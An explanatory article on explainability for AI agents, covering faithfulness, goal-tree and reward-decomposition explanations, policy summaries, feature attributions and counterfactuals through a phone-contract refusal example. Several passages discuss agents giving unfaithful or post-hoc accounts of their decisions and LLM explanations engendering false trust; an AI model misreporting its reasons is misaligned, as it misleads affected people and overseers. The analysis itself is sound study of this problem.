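# Explainability for AI decision-making agents: trust, legal compliance, user understanding and satisfaction

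## What does it mean for an AI agent to explain a decision, and who needs it to?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to the people who build them, use them or live with the results. Over the past decade, most of its methods dealt with systems that give a single output, such as a diagnosis from a scan. An AI agent instead chooses and takes actions towards a goal, often several in sequence, with little or no human approval of each step. Some agents search for a plan, some learn from rewards which action pays off, and some act on a score. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues note in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) that the dominant kind now runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues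 (2026) call the language model the agent's reasoning engine. The software around it adds memory, access to outside tools and a loop that feeds the result of each action into the next choice.

A phone company might let an AI agent handle applications for monthly contracts. The agent reads the form, fetches the applicant's file from a credit bureau and computes a score. Then it accepts the applicant, asks for a deposit, refers the case to a member of staff, or refuses. It refuses one applicant without anyone at the company looking at the application, and the applicant calls to ask for the reason.

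The company is the agent's operator, the organisation that deploys it and is accountable for its decisions. The call-centre worker is a user, someone who works with the agent or acts on its output. The applicant is an affected person, someone the agent made a decision about, who may never have used it.

### What counts as an explanation

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) deliberately define an explanation broadly, as any evidence, support or reasoning that bears on a system's output or process. A printout of the applicant's score would count. The report separately requires that the applicant can understand the explanation, that it correctly reflects how the agent decided, and that the system works only in the conditions its designers intended and when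 it has enough confidence in its output.

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue that a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose behind the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. It must approximate the truth but need not be strictly true. They discuss a bank customer who hears only that the algorithm returned a "no", and compare this to telling a child who wants another piece of candy "because I said so". The child has been given a reason, but it appeals to authority and gives no insight into how the answer came about.

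Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the decision, and it matters a good deal. Suppose the agent refused an application because the address on the form did not match the credit file, but the company's letter gives a short credit history as the reason. The letter is clear, answers the question, and gives the applicant something to do. But if the applicant spends a year building up credit and applies again with the same address, the application will fail for the same reason as before.

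An explanation's faithfulness is independent of whether the decision was right. Phillips and colleagues call faithfulness "explanation accuracy" and separate it from decision accuracy. An agent can misreport its grounds for correctly refusing an applicant, or report them exactly when the refusal was wrong. The applicant is better off with the exact report because it gives them something to contest. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) use "justification" for an argument that a decision is correct, which need not reflect how the system reached it. Post-hoc explanations are the most likely to become justifications because a separate step generates them after the decision, often without access to the system's internal workings.

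An explanation can legitimately leave things out, within limits. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, a neuroscience professor explains the same finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and a parent. A short explanation can omit most of the process and still be faithful about the part it covers.

A system can be transparent, interpretable or explainable without being the other two, so treating the terms as synonyms, as many writers do, causes confusion. Transparency is openness about the system. The phone company is transparent if it tells applicants that an agent makes the decision, which data the agent uses and who is responsible for the agent. Interpretability is a property of the model, which has to be simple enough for a person to read, like a short decision tree or a scorecard that adds up points. Explainability is the ability to give someone an account of a decision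 that they can understand, and a system may have it even if its model is far too large to read. The company could publish everything about its data sources and still be unable to explain a decision to the applicant.

Not every source uses these terms this way. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework the institute is now revising, ties transparency to "what happened" in the system, explainability to "how" it made a decision and interpretability to "why". Rosenfeld and Richardson call a model transparent only when its user can easily follow its actual logic, which is roughly what other writers call interpretable.

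### What an agent adds to the problem

With a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, there is one output to explain. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write this as y = f(x): an input x goes in, a prediction y comes out, and the explanation relates the two. It often takes the form of a feature attribution, a division of the model's output among its inputs that shows how much each contributed. For an agent they replace the single prediction with a trajectory:

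τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t is the action it takes and o_t is what it then observes. In the phone case, the request to the credit bureau is an action, the file that comes back is an observation, and the agent's revised picture of the applicant is the next state. The cause of the refusal may lie in any of these. For example, the bureau may have returned the file of someone with the same name, and the agent may have acted sensibly on the wrong file. A feature attribution for the score would correctly show that missed payments lowered it, but not that the payments were someone else's.

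Chaduvula and colleagues tested how well attribution methods carry over from classification tasks to language-model agents. On a classification task, two standard methods produced stable rankings of the features (a rank correlation of 0.86). On two agent benchmarks, one of them set in airline customer service, the same methods could show which broad kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but they could not reliably locate what had gone wrong in a particular run. A language model did locate such faults when it read the full log of each run and checked it against a list of behavioural rules. One of these faults, losing track of the state of the task, was 2.7 times as prevalent in failed runs as in successful ones.

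That result supports the case for explaining whole trajectories, but it depends on how reliable the judging model was. Vineis and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading language models were unreliable at finding and diagnosing failures from agents' logs.

An agent also has alternatives. The phone agent had four options, and the applicant may accept that the score was low and still wonder why the company did not take a deposit. An answer to "why did you do this instead of that?" is a contrastive explanation, and it must draw on the agent's options and aims as well as the score.

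The company might also split the work among several agents, with one fetching data, another scoring and a third writing the letter. For such systems, *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) recommends explanations that set out what the system did, in what order and why, and that label each step with the sub-agent that performed it. According to the paper, ChatGPT's agent mode shows every action as it works, which gives users too many steps to review and may make them less inclined to oversee the agent at all.

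### Explaining a model and explaining a purpose

Research on explaining what an agent was trying to do has its own name and its own history. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, gave the name "explainable agency" to an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. Their example is a robot that plans a military mission, carries it out, and then faces a debriefing by its human supervisor. There were precedents. Some early expert systems, programs that reasoned from encoded specialist knowledge, replayed their chains of reasoning on request, and from the 1990s a few simulated combat agents recorded their decisions and answered questions about them. But Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all four of the abilities they thought necessary:

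- explaining the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it preferred one;
- reporting which actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the listener requires;
- explaining where events departed from the plan and how it adapted;
- putting all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

The phone agent would therefore have to report that it considered a deposit and why it decided against one. If the credit bureau timed out on the first request, the agent would have to report that too. To do this, it needs records. Langley and colleagues wanted agents to keep a memory of the options and values they considered as well as the steps they took. If the phone agent doesn't record that it considered a deposit, no one can establish later whether it did.

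*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) distinguishes data-driven XAI, which explains machine-learning models, from goal-driven XAI, which explains what autonomous agents do. Most research has been on explaining machine-learning models. People explain their choices by referring to what they wanted, what they believed and what they valued more than the alternative, and goal-driven explanations take the same form. Such explanations are easiest to produce for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, because designers program them in similar terms.

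The refusal calls for both kinds of explanation. An explanation of the learned model would show why the score was low, and an explanation of the agent's goals and rules would show why it refused at that score when it could have asked for a deposit or passed the case to a person.

### Who asks about the refusal

Besold and Uckelman list five reasonable answers to the question of why a car is red, among them that it reflects light of certain wavelengths, that its owner likes red, and that the dealer had nothing else in stock. Which answer works as an explanation depends on who is asking and what they hope to do with it. A physics class and a friend of the owner will need different answers. At least six people or bodies are asking about the phone company's refusal.

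The applicant wants to know whether the refusal rests on a mistake and, if not, what would have to change. A few plain sentences about their own case are enough. A counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change, works well here, provided it is faithful.

The call-centre worker has little time with the applicant on the phone. They have to pass on the reason accurately and judge whether the refusal looks odd enough to send to a colleague who can overturn it.

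The operator cares less about a single refusal than about patterns, such as whether the agent is turning away customers who would have paid or refusing people on grounds the company never approved. The operator also has reasons to limit explanations. *Benefits and risks*, part of the guidance on explaining AI decisions from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), records worries from the ICO's consultation with industry that explanations might disclose commercially sensitive material, expose other people's personal data, or help applicants game the system. The ICO thinks the kinds of explanation it recommends will not normally give away trade secrets, but it accepts that a company hunting for fraud has stronger grounds for limiting what it tells people.

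An auditor starts by doubting the explanation, so they need evidence to check it against. They check whether the file the agent fetched belonged to this applicant, whether the company's policy calls for a refusal at that score, and whether similar applicants got the same treatment. A regulator asks whether the operator met its legal duties to this applicant and to everyone else the agent refused.

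The developer wants detail that would overwhelm the other five: the exact request to the credit bureau, the reply, the version of the model, and the step at which the run went wrong. Existing tools mostly serve developers. Vineis and colleagues describe research on explaining agents as largely driven by industry and focused on debugging and failure detection, and say it still serves regulators, operators and end users poorly. This complaint predates language-model agents. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021) uses the term "stakeholders' desiderata" for the interests, expectations and demands of everyone with a stake in a system, and argues that much earlier research developed new methods without evaluating whether they helped satisfy any of these.

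### Four goals, usually promised together

The people asking about the refusal want different things from an explanation, but sponsors and regulators hope explanations will serve four main goals, each with its own test of success.

- Calibrated trust is trust that is high where the agent is right and low where it is wrong, and an explanation achieves it if the call-centre worker stands by the sound refusals and sends the faulty ones for review.
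- For legal compliance, the operator must give each person the explanation that the law entitles them to, in a form that a regulator or court would accept.
- An explanation produces understanding if its recipient can then predict what the agent would do with a changed application, or can find the fault in this one.
- Satisfaction is the recipient's own judgement that the explanation is adequate for their purpose.

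An explanation can meet one of these goals and fail another. An applicant who receives the false letter about credit history may be entirely satisfied with it. They may also feel that they now understand the agent (perceived understanding) yet fail any test of what it would do next (measured understanding). Trust is similarly distinct from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, whereas reliance is whether a person accepts, checks or rejects the agent's output.

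The best-known attempt to reach several of the goals at once came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues report in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that the agency formulated the programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021. Its August 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked for techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. The programme covered agents from the start. One of its two challenge areas was data analysis, and the other was the decision policies of a simulated autonomous system, whose operator needs to know how it behaves before choosing its missions.

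In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha explained how the goals were connected. A user receives a decision with an explanation, which may satisfy the user and also shapes their mental model, their internal picture of how the system works. The mental model and the system's recommendations then affect how well the user performs the task, and the whole process affects how much the user trusts the system. Gunning and Aha recognised that performance might fall and that the resulting trust might be inappropriate. The programme's evaluation framework therefore measured satisfaction, mental model, task performance and appropriate trust separately. It compared people who received full explanations with people who received partial ones or none.

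Civilian guidance adds legal compliance, which DARPA did not measure. Phillips and colleagues attribute the demand for explanations partly to laws that require information about the reasoning behind decisions, and partly to the wish for trustworthy AI. The ICO tells organisations that explaining AI-assisted decisions can help them comply with the law, build trust with customers and improve their internal governance, and that the public will be better informed.

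These documents mean different things by trust. DARPA wanted people to trust appropriately, which includes distrusting a system that deserves distrust. The ICO presents trust as a business benefit that may give a company an advantage over less open competitors, and it lists distrust among the risks of providing too much information. NIST expects transparency to increase confidence in a system by promoting understanding. Yet a faithful explanation of the refusal that rested on a stranger's credit file should lower the applicant's confidence in the agent. That outcome would meet DARPA's goal, but a company that sent the explanation to win customers' trust would probably regret it.

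## How do agents built on plans, rewards or scores produce explanations?

An explanation of the phone company's refusal can be faithful only if a program can retrieve the grounds for the refusal. A planning agent works through goals and conditions that a programmer wrote down, so much of what it can report is already close to words. An agent that learns from rewards stores what it learns as numbers, usually in a neural network, and nobody wrote a reason for any of them. A scoring system applies a formula, which may be one line of arithmetic or have millions of terms.

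### Reading reasons off a plan

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has beliefs about its surroundings, desires (the goals it pursues) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). The programmer gives the agent a library of plans, each with a condition that must hold before the agent may use it. Winikoff represents such a library as a tree, called a goal-plan tree, with goals at the branching points and actions at the tips. To achieve some goals, the agent must complete every step beneath them, while for others it chooses one option whose condition holds. Each action has a precondition, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and a postcondition, which the action makes true.

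Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. In outline, its tree looks like this:

```
get coffee: choose one
    kitchen coffee (if a staff card is available): do in order
        get a staff card: choose one
            get own card (if the agent has one)
            get a colleague's card (if one is available)
        go to the kitchen
        get the coffee
    office coffee (if Ann is in her office): do in order
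        go to the office, get a pod, get the coffee
    shop coffee (if the agent has money): do in order
        go to the shop, pay, get the coffee
```

A colleague's card is available and the agent has money, but Ann is out. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The algorithm starts at that action and works up the tree.

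1. It collects desires from the goals above the action. It skips any goal that only offers a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee". That leaves one desire, kitchen coffee.
2. It collects beliefs from the conditions that made the action possible. These are the conditions on the action and on the goals above it, plus the preconditions of the action and of earlier actions, except those that an earlier step was bound to bring about. It then adds any failed condition that closed off another option. Here the agent believed that it had its own card, that a staff card was available and that Ann was not in her office.
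3. It collects "valuings", Winikoff's word for preferences. Wherever the agent had a choice, the algorithm looks for options that were open but that the agent passed over, and records that the agent valued the chosen one more. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

That makes six factors for a small action. Four of them explain why the agent was trying to get kitchen coffee, and someone who asks "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" doesn't need them.

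For this contrastive question, the algorithm finds the point where the paths to the two actions divide, which is the goal of getting a staff card. It discards the goals and conditions above that point, since they would also have held if the agent had taken the colleague's card. It also discards the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff bases this step on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, reasoning that a person who questions this particular action presumably found the earlier ones unsurprising. The remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using that card to using a colleague's.

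The alternative determines how much shorter the answer gets. If the question is "why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the same rules keep all six factors, because the two options split at the top of the tree. When the questioner names no alternative, the algorithm generates an answer for each action the agent could have started with instead, and merges the answers. If it chooses an alternative that the questioner did not have in mind, the short answer may not address their question at all.

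Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, and the settings imitated the tree of an existing pancake-making robot. For every action, a program produced the full explanation and a contrastive one for each valid alternative. When the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and the other for a logistics application. The test on random trees measured only length, because their conditions are meaningless labels. Winikoff also tested the explanations on people, with mixed results.

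Such explanations are strongly faithful because the algorithm reads the same tree that the agent executes and uses the truth values that the conditions had when the agent reached them. The valuings are the weak point because the algorithm infers them from the choice itself. An agent that picked at random between two open options would get the same explanation as one with a real preference. The explanation also omits what makes the agent's own card better, although Winikoff notes that programmers can add values to the tree to make this more precise.

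Another way to find the missing reason is to ask what the rejected option would have led to. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that took road A. If the other route would have been slower, the explanation is that the vehicle took road A to save time. This explanation depends on a prediction about a journey that never happened, and it is faithful only if the vehicle compared travel times when it chose.

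Neither approach explains where a belief came from. If Ann was in her office all along, the agent will faithfully report its mistaken belief that she was out. Winikoff's algorithm also needs a tree, which most current agents don't have. He suggests it might extend to other agents if someone models their observed behaviour as a graph and ascribes beliefs and intentions to them, but an observer would then be supplying what a BDI program already contains. A language-model agent can write out reasons without a tree, but nothing in that process guarantees that the reasons match the decision.

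### Splitting a learned value into its parts

Reinforcement learning replaces the written plan with trial and error. The agent takes an action in some state of the world and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials it learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Many such agents estimate a Q-value for every action:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The Q-value of action a in state s is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes a and follows its policy afterwards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value has a definite reason for each choice, but that reason is a single number that combines everything the designer chose to reward.

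Reward decomposition keeps the ingredients separate. The designer writes the reward as a sum of components, such as speed and safety for a driverless car, and the agent learns one Q-value for each component c:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained simulated motorway cars in this way. The components share the lower layers of one neural network, each has its own output, and the car adds the outputs together to choose. Here are invented numbers for a car that can either accelerate or move to the right-hand lane:

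| | Speed | Right-hand lane | Avoiding crashes | Total Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 4 | 8 | −2 | 10 |
| Accelerate | 9 | 2 | −6 | 5 |
| Difference | −5 | +6 | +4 | +5 |

The car moves right because 10 is more than 5. The bottom row is a reward difference explanation. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives its formula as Δ(s, a₁, a₂) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂), computed separately for each component. It shows that the car gave up some speed for the lane and a lower risk of crashing. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the lane alone is enough, because it adds 6 and the loss of speed subtracts 5. The shorter explanation leaves out the safety gain, which a passenger might care about more than the lane.

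Septon and colleagues stress that decomposition is part of the agent. The car chooses by adding up the same numbers that the explanation displays. A saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced an action, comes from a separate step after training and may not match how the agent decides. Decomposition also does not seem to hinder learning much, as the motorway cars learned about as well with it as without it.

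The explanation leaves out how the car arrived at each number. A car that puts its crash risk at −2 because it has not detected a motorcyclist will give a faithful explanation of a dangerous choice. The designer also has to pick the components before training starts, so no explanation can mention passenger comfort unless the designer made it a separate component.

### Explaining an agent that is already trained

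Operators often want explanations from an agent whose training did not split the reward into components. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the reward after training. A language model reads the code that computes the reward, identifies its parts and rewrites the code to return each part separately. A simulator then runs the agent forward and adds up the components. The system also matches questions in ordinary language to the right explanation tool, with 96.7% accuracy in tests on a controller that keeps water tanks at set levels.

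*TalkToAgent* can also compare the agent's behaviour with a different style of behaviour, whereas earlier methods compared its action with one other action at a single moment. An engineer can ask what a more conservative controller would have done, and the system generates one by damping each change in the controls. If the original controller raised a pump from 4 volts to 6, a version with a damping factor of 0.5 would raise it to 5. The simulator then shows the outcome under each controller.

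The decomposition is less closely tied to the decision, however, because the controller's network outputs the pump voltages directly, without adding up any components. It therefore describes what the controller's policy leads to, which may not be what produced a particular voltage. The language model that puts the results into words can also introduce errors.

Decomposition by component also hides timing. A Q-value of 10 could mean a large reward soon or a larger one much later. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split the value by time step as well:

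Q(s, a) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹O_{H−1} + c

Here O_h is the outcome expected h steps after the action, H is the number of steps the explanation covers, and c is the remainder from later steps. The outcome can be a reward, one component of the reward, or the probability of an event such as a collision. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, c is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) in size. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, this limit is about 0.05, while Q can be as large as 10. Few explanation methods give a limit on how much they omit. The method learns its forecasts from experience, without a simulator. It also learns them for actions the agent rejected, so it can answer contrastive questions. The limit covers only the omitted future, and the forecasts themselves can still be wrong.

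*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents SPOT, a method that explains an agent's decision with a tree of possible futures. SPOT samples many actions from the agent's policy in the current state and counts how often each comes up. It simulates the result of each distinct action, then repeats the procedure from there to a fixed depth. The explanation follows the most frequent branch and compares it with the branch that starts from the second most frequent action. Gozlan and Goldman tried SPOT on an agent that recommends traffic-light phases to a human operator, who decides whether to follow the recommendations. The tree shows the operator what happens to a long queue next in the simulation, while a feature attribution for the current moment can show only that the queue influenced the recommendation.

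Gozlan and Goldman prove that, as the number of samples grows, the most frequent action in the tree becomes the one that is most likely under the agent's policy. They also prove that this guarantee fails when the agent is close to indifferent between actions. With four nearly equal options, the most frequent action in the tree will be the wrong one about three times in four. For agents that have only Q-values, the method converts these into probabilities, so the tree can contain branches that an agent that always takes the best-valued action would never enter. The proof covers only which action the agent prefers, not its reasons. The agent may have learned its behaviour without ever looking ahead, in which case the tree would show consequences that played no part in its choice.

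Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in *CausalXRL*, which records a trained agent at play and draws a graph of which quantities drive which others. For a strategy game, experts first choose quantities that people can follow, such as the number of barracks or enemy heavy units. For each pair, a statistical model estimates how much a change in one quantity alters the other while the rest stay fixed. The graph gets an arrow only if the estimated effects lie almost entirely on one side of zero. For one moment of a game, the arrows led from barracks to ranged units to fewer enemy heavy units, and a ranged unit from the new barracks later destroyed an enemy heavy unit.

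Across four test environments, Zhang and colleagues predicted 86.0% to 91.4% of the agents' actions from these graphs. An ordinary decision tree did better in the simplest environment (94.1% against 91.4%) and worse in the other three. The test counted only situations in which the graph gave at least one cause for the action. The method also assumes that the experts' list includes every relevant quantity. If one is missing, the graph may show a coincidence as a cause. Zhang and colleagues say the graphs are meant to be faithful to the agent's behavior, not to recover its internal reasoning. This makes them useful for anticipating the agent's next move but a poor basis for telling an affected person why the agent acted as it did.

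### Summarising a whole policy

Explanations of single actions give little idea of how an agent behaves in general, and no one has time to watch it in every state. A policy summary shows a small selection of states and what the agent does in them. The standard method, HIGHLIGHTS, dates from 2018 and looks for states where the choice matters most. It scores the importance of a state as follows:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

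HIGHLIGHTS picks the most important states from recordings of an agent and shows them as short clips. A state's importance is the difference between the values of the best and worst actions available in it. For example, if a car is closing in on a slow lorry, braking might have a value of 8 and accelerating a value of −10, so the state's importance is 18. On an empty road, where the two values are 8 and 7, the importance is 1. One variant also leaves out states that closely resemble ones already in the summary.

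This formula can give a high score to a state where the choice is easy, such as one where one of five actions is disastrous and the other four are equally good. Any sensible driver would avoid the disastrous action. Septon and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the best and second-best actions in Pacman.

A more serious weakness is that importance depends on the values the agent itself assigns to actions. A car that has never learned that cyclists are fragile will assign similar values to passing closely and giving way. The state then looks unimportant, and the summary leaves out the clip a safety reviewer needs. The clips are faithful in that they show what the agent did, but they give no reasons, so viewers have to find the pattern themselves. Viewers also have different expectations. A paper on Bayesian summaries in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence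 through Theory of Mind* (2025) criticises the usual selection methods for ignoring this, and treats the choice of clips as a problem of updating the viewer's beliefs.

Some newer methods find the pattern for the viewer. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) summarises how a team of agents coordinates. In a 20-person study, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with these summaries, compared with 3.1 with an earlier kind that required them to compare graphs to work out the coordination.

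*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to summarize an agent's behavior. A program turns 50 recorded runs of the agent into text, and the model describes the patterns it finds, such as following the right-hand wall until the agent meets an obstacle. Six researchers in the field judged the statements in these summaries, and the average precision was 0.819, with partial agreement counting as half. All the experts who assessed one agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls".

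Among 192 members of the public, 75.5% thought the written summary was better than the HIGHLIGHTS video for understanding the agent, but it did not make them better at identifying the right agent. Some participants praised the text for explaining why the agent acted as it did. However, the language model was given only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons in the summary were guesses based on behaviour.

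*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) checks guesses of this kind by turning the text into explicit rules and measuring how well the rules reproduce the agent's decisions. If they do so well enough, the operator can replace the neural network with the rules, which makes the explanation faithful by construction. Such checks are still unusual. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticizes well-known summary methods for relying only on user studies for evaluation.

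Some faults show up neither in a single decision nor in a general summary. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) imagine a music service that responds to 10% of requests with the same song, *The Final Countdown*. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so explaining any one choice would not reveal the fault, and a summary of the whole policy would hide it among everything the service does well. When they sorted the research covered by three surveys, they found 105 papers on explaining single actions and 192 on explaining whole policies, but none that let a user ask about a specified pattern of behaviour. They propose measuring how strongly a policy shows such a pattern, so that a user can ask why that number is high. For the phone company, the number might be the refusal rate among people who have recently moved. So far, they have only defined the problem and suggested how to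 adapt three existing methods to it.

It is also hard to say which of these methods works best, because their outputs are so different. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan to compare them with a practical test. They would break an agent on purpose, for instance by making a temperature sensor read five degrees too high. An AI coding agent would then try to repair it using one explanation method, and the method's score would be how well the repaired agent performs. The plan includes a control with no explanation method, which seems wise, but there are no results yet.

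### Explaining a score: the phone refusal

The phone company's agent acts on a score. Suppose the formula is:

score = 40 + 0.5 × monthly income in hundreds of euros + years at current address − 15 × missed payments

The agent accepts anyone who scores 50 or more. The applicant earns €2,000 a month, has lived at the same address for one year and has one missed payment on file. The score is 40 + 10 + 1 − 15 = 36, so the agent refuses.

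The best explanation of a score from a formula this short is the formula itself, because it is complete and anyone can check the sum. But a company whose model has hundreds of inputs, or that doesn't want to publish its weights, needs some other way to report the part that matters to this applicant.

#### Dividing up the score

A feature attribution divides the gap between this applicant and some reference point among the inputs. Take an average applicant as the reference:

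| | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,000 (10 points) | €2,500 (12.5 points) | −2.5 |
| Years at address | 1 (1 point) | 6 (6 points) | −5 |
| Missed payments | 1 (−15 points) | 0.2 (−3 points) | −12 |
| Score | 36 | 55.5 | −19.5 |

The contributions add up to the whole gap of 19.5 points, and the missed payment accounts for most of it. The sums are easy because each input adds its points independently of the others. In most learned models the effect of one input depends on the rest, and it is no longer obvious how to share out the result. The most common solution comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the members of a team. For input i out of a set F of n inputs, the contribution is:

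φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values and the others have the average applicant's values. The second bracket is the change in the output when input i also switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket weights that change by the share of possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The method switches the inputs from the average applicant's values to the real applicant's, one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each input's switch across those orders.

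Each input's contribution to the score is the figure in the table, whatever order the inputs are changed in. Order does matter for the decision, which flips at a score of 50. The agent accepts the average applicant, and there are six possible orders in which to change that applicant's three inputs to those of the refused applicant. The missed payment flips the decision to a refusal in four of them, the income in one and the address in one. The missed payment therefore gets two-thirds of the responsibility for the refusal, and income and address get a sixth each, although the address lowered the score by twice as many points as the income. Both breakdowns are correct, one for the score and the other for the refusal. If a letter lists "the main factors" without specifying which breakdown it uses, the applicant cannot check it.

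The exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets to try, so software such as SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, usually relies on shortcuts or approximations. Mixing two people's values can also produce impossible applicants, such as an 18-year-old who has lived at the same address for 20 years, and the model's output for such a person may mean little. Other attribution methods can divide the same result differently, which gives an operator some room to choose a convenient method.

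An attribution is faithful when the contributions come from the model that made the decision, the calculation is accurate, and the explanation states the reference point, since the contributions depend on it. If the reference point were an applicant with the same income and address but no missed payments, the missed payment would account for the whole difference in score.

Most importantly, an attribution doesn't show what to do about the result. If the applicant read the table as advice and brought their income and length of residence up to average, their score would rise by 7.5 points to 43.5, and the agent would refuse them again.

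#### Searching for a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly. The applicant is 14 points short, and each of these changes would reverse the refusal on its own:

- no missed payment, which gives a score of 51;
- 15 years at the same address, which gives exactly 50;
- an income of €4,800 a month, which also gives 50.

A larger model needs a search. If x is the real application, f is the model and d measures how far apart two applications are, the search looks for the closest application x′ that gets the desired result:

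minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 50

A common way to measure distance is to add up the changes, each divided by a typical amount sᵢ for that input:

d(x, x′) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / sᵢ

Someone has to choose those amounts. If the company treats one missed payment, five years of residence and €500 of monthly income as changes of equal size, the three options above have distances of 1, 2.8 and 5.6, and the search returns the missed payment.

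That is useful if the payment belongs to someone else, because the applicant then knows exactly what to dispute. An applicant who really missed the payment cannot change that. If the search has to leave that input fixed, it returns the next nearest change, which is to wait 14 years. A useful search therefore needs limits on which inputs may change, in which direction and by how much. It should also consider combinations of changes. For example, an income of €3,800 and six years at the address would also reach 50, although few applicants would find this much more encouraging than a 14-year wait.

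The changes an explanation suggests depend on the desired result as well as the distance. The changes above answer the question "why did you refuse me instead of accepting me?" If the company also offered contracts with a deposit to applicants with at least 40 points, this applicant would be only four points short of one, and an extra €800 a month would be enough.

The same idea applies to agents that learn from rewards. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a search for a state that is similar to the real one but in which the agent would have acted differently. Researchers have so far applied this only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

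A counterfactual leaves out most of the reasons for a decision. "You would have been accepted with no missed payment" is true, but it leaves out that the applicant's income and length of residence were also below average. It also leaves out that the statement would be false at a slightly lower income of €1,700 a month, where the score without the missed payment is 49.5. The great advantage of a counterfactual is that the company can test it by making the change described in the explanation, running the application again and checking whether the agent accepts it. The test has to cover the whole agent, including the credit-bureau request and any checks outside the formula. An application that reaches 51 points will still fail if the agent refuses everyone whose address does not match their credit file.

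## Do the reasons given by language-model agents describe how they decided?

Suppose the phone company replaces its scoring formula with a language-model agent. The agent reads the form and the credit file, writes a few paragraphs weighing them up, and refuses the applicant. If asked why, it answers immediately in clear English, without a goal tree, reward components or a formula. But this answer is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the agent reached its decision.

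### Four accounts of one refusal

The company could show an applicant or an auditor four different things:

- The raw reasoning trace is the text the model writes before it answers or acts, which many researchers call its chain of thought. The model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The trace can therefore influence the decision.
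- A summary of the trace is a shorter and tidier version, which a second model can write. For a study of how explanations affect trust, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had GPT-4o-mini condense the traces of another model, DeepSeek R1.
- For a post-hoc explanation, a model receives the finished answer and writes a case for it. Palod and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to explain R1's answers, so the model that explained them had no part in producing them. The closing message in which an agent reports what it has done is also post-hoc.
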